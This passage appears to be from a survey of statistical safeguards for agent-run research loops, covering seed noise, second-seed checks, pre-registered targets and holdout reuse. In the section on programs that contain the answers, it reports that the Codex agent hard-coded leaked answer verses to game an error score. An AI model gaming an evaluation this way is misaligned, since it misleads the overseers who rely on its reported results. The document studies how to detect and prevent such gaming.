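| 128 audit items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removes most of the average bias, but its estimate can still be off by several points in either direction on a particular task because the inherited luck affects all candidates at once. The audit has no such bias, but with only 64 items its typical error was 5.7 points, about as large as the average real gain of 6.2. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred audit items.

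*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) separates searching from reporting. Three runs of an unchanged system solved 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but 20 tasks changed between success and failure from run to run. The researchers let a new version replace the old one if it succeeds in at least three more validation attempts and is no less safe. They calculated that a change with no effect passes the three-attempt margin about 28% of the time. They accept this because the rule only decides what the search keeps, and every claim rests on held-out tasks that they run three times.

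### Gains that must exceed the seed noise

When research agents train models, luck in training also affects the scores. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that all build on one shared best model, the champion. If a lucky run becomes champion, every later comparison uses the wrong baseline, a problem called champion pollution. The agents measure how much the score varies between seeds. A new model becomes champion immediately if it gains more than two standard deviations. A smaller gain counts only if a second run with another seed also beats the champion.

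If the champion's recorded score is exactly right, a useless change still passes this second-seed check about 26% of the time, compared with 50% under the simple rule. If the recorded score is too high by one standard deviation, a useless change passes only about 3% of the time, but a real improvement of one standard deviation passes only 26% of the time.

*ScienceClaw* (2026) sets a minimum number of individual tasks that must improve. Suppose a useless change affects two tasks, and each has a 10% chance of improving by luck and a 10% chance of getting worse. Keeping any net gain accepts the change 17% of the time, while requiring both tasks to improve accepts it 1% of the time. The stricter rule also rarely accepts a change that really helps only one task. *MLE Agents* (2026), which describes agents that tune a large recommendation system, requires each candidate to beat a check on training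 variation from the same round by a fixed margin. The team then tested the final model separately on live users.

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) have an agent tune programs that steer a spacecraft. The search runs on single noisy results, and they check only its outcome. They retrain the best few configurations with ten new seeds and accept a result only if its average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations of the seed noise. In a rendezvous task, the baseline missed its target by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The agent's configuration missed by 0.10 metres, an improvement of 15 standard deviations.

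The new seeds also changed which configuration ranked first. In a docking task, where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33, but the same configuration averaged 0.61 over ten seeds. Jain and Linares reported another configuration, which averaged 0.38. The two-standard-deviation rule made little difference, since both improvements were far larger than the noise. New seeds don't remove the luck that comes from the 128 starting positions on which the agent scored every configuration.

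A target that researchers fix in advance can serve the same purpose. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, had agents write down a prediction before each experiment on robot navigation. The agents recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because they had predicted at least 3. The project's highest score, 92.43, came from trying five values of a filter setting and using the same tests to choose the best value and to score it. The paper flags this result and warns that the score's confidence interval doesn't account for the selection.

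### Programs that contain the answers

Some of the gain in a search loop can come from memorised answers, which seed checks cannot detect because a stored answer is right every time. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had to write a program that finds which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy transcript of a recitation. The task came from a real product, and the agents kept each change that lowered an error score on a fixed set of recordings.

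Over three runs each, Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program also matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer. Hard-coding the answers was easy because the scoring script printed the correct verses whenever a program got a recording wrong.

In a second study, the researchers kept 107 recordings as a test set, stopped printing the correct answers, told the agents about the test set, and isolated the runs from one another. The programs no longer contained stored verse numbers. Codex still did better on the recordings it optimised, with an average error of 0.020 against 0.069. On the test recordings its average was worse, 0.251 against 0.121, because of one mistake. The set had only two recordings that were not recitations, and missing one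 of them added 0.5 to a program's error. Without that component, Codex did better, 0.085 against 0.121. The researchers changed four things at once, so the study does not show which change stopped the memorising.

### Reusing a held-out set

A held-out set normally serves only once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, worked out how to use one repeatedly. In their method, Thresholdout, the researchers never see the held-out items. They send questions, such as how accurate a new version is, to a program that works as follows:

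1. The program calculates the accuracy on the training items and on the held-out items.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which the researchers could have calculated themselves. It adds random noise to this comparison.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with noise added and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any single held-out item. With n items, noise of size σ and a budget of B, replacing one item changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e^(2B/(σn)). For 1,000 items and noise of one percentage point, the factor is 1.2 with a budget of one and 7.4 with a budget of ten. When the factor is near 1, the researchers learn almost nothing about individual items, so they cannot fit a program to them. With 16 items and a budget of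 one, it would take about ten points of noise to bring the factor down to 3.5, and that much noise would hide most gains.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that Thresholdout can handle a number of bad ideas that grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The paper's own method answers only yes or no. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions a related method by Blum and Hardt for competition leaderboards, which publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. The team never sees small lucky gains, so they can't influence its next attempt.
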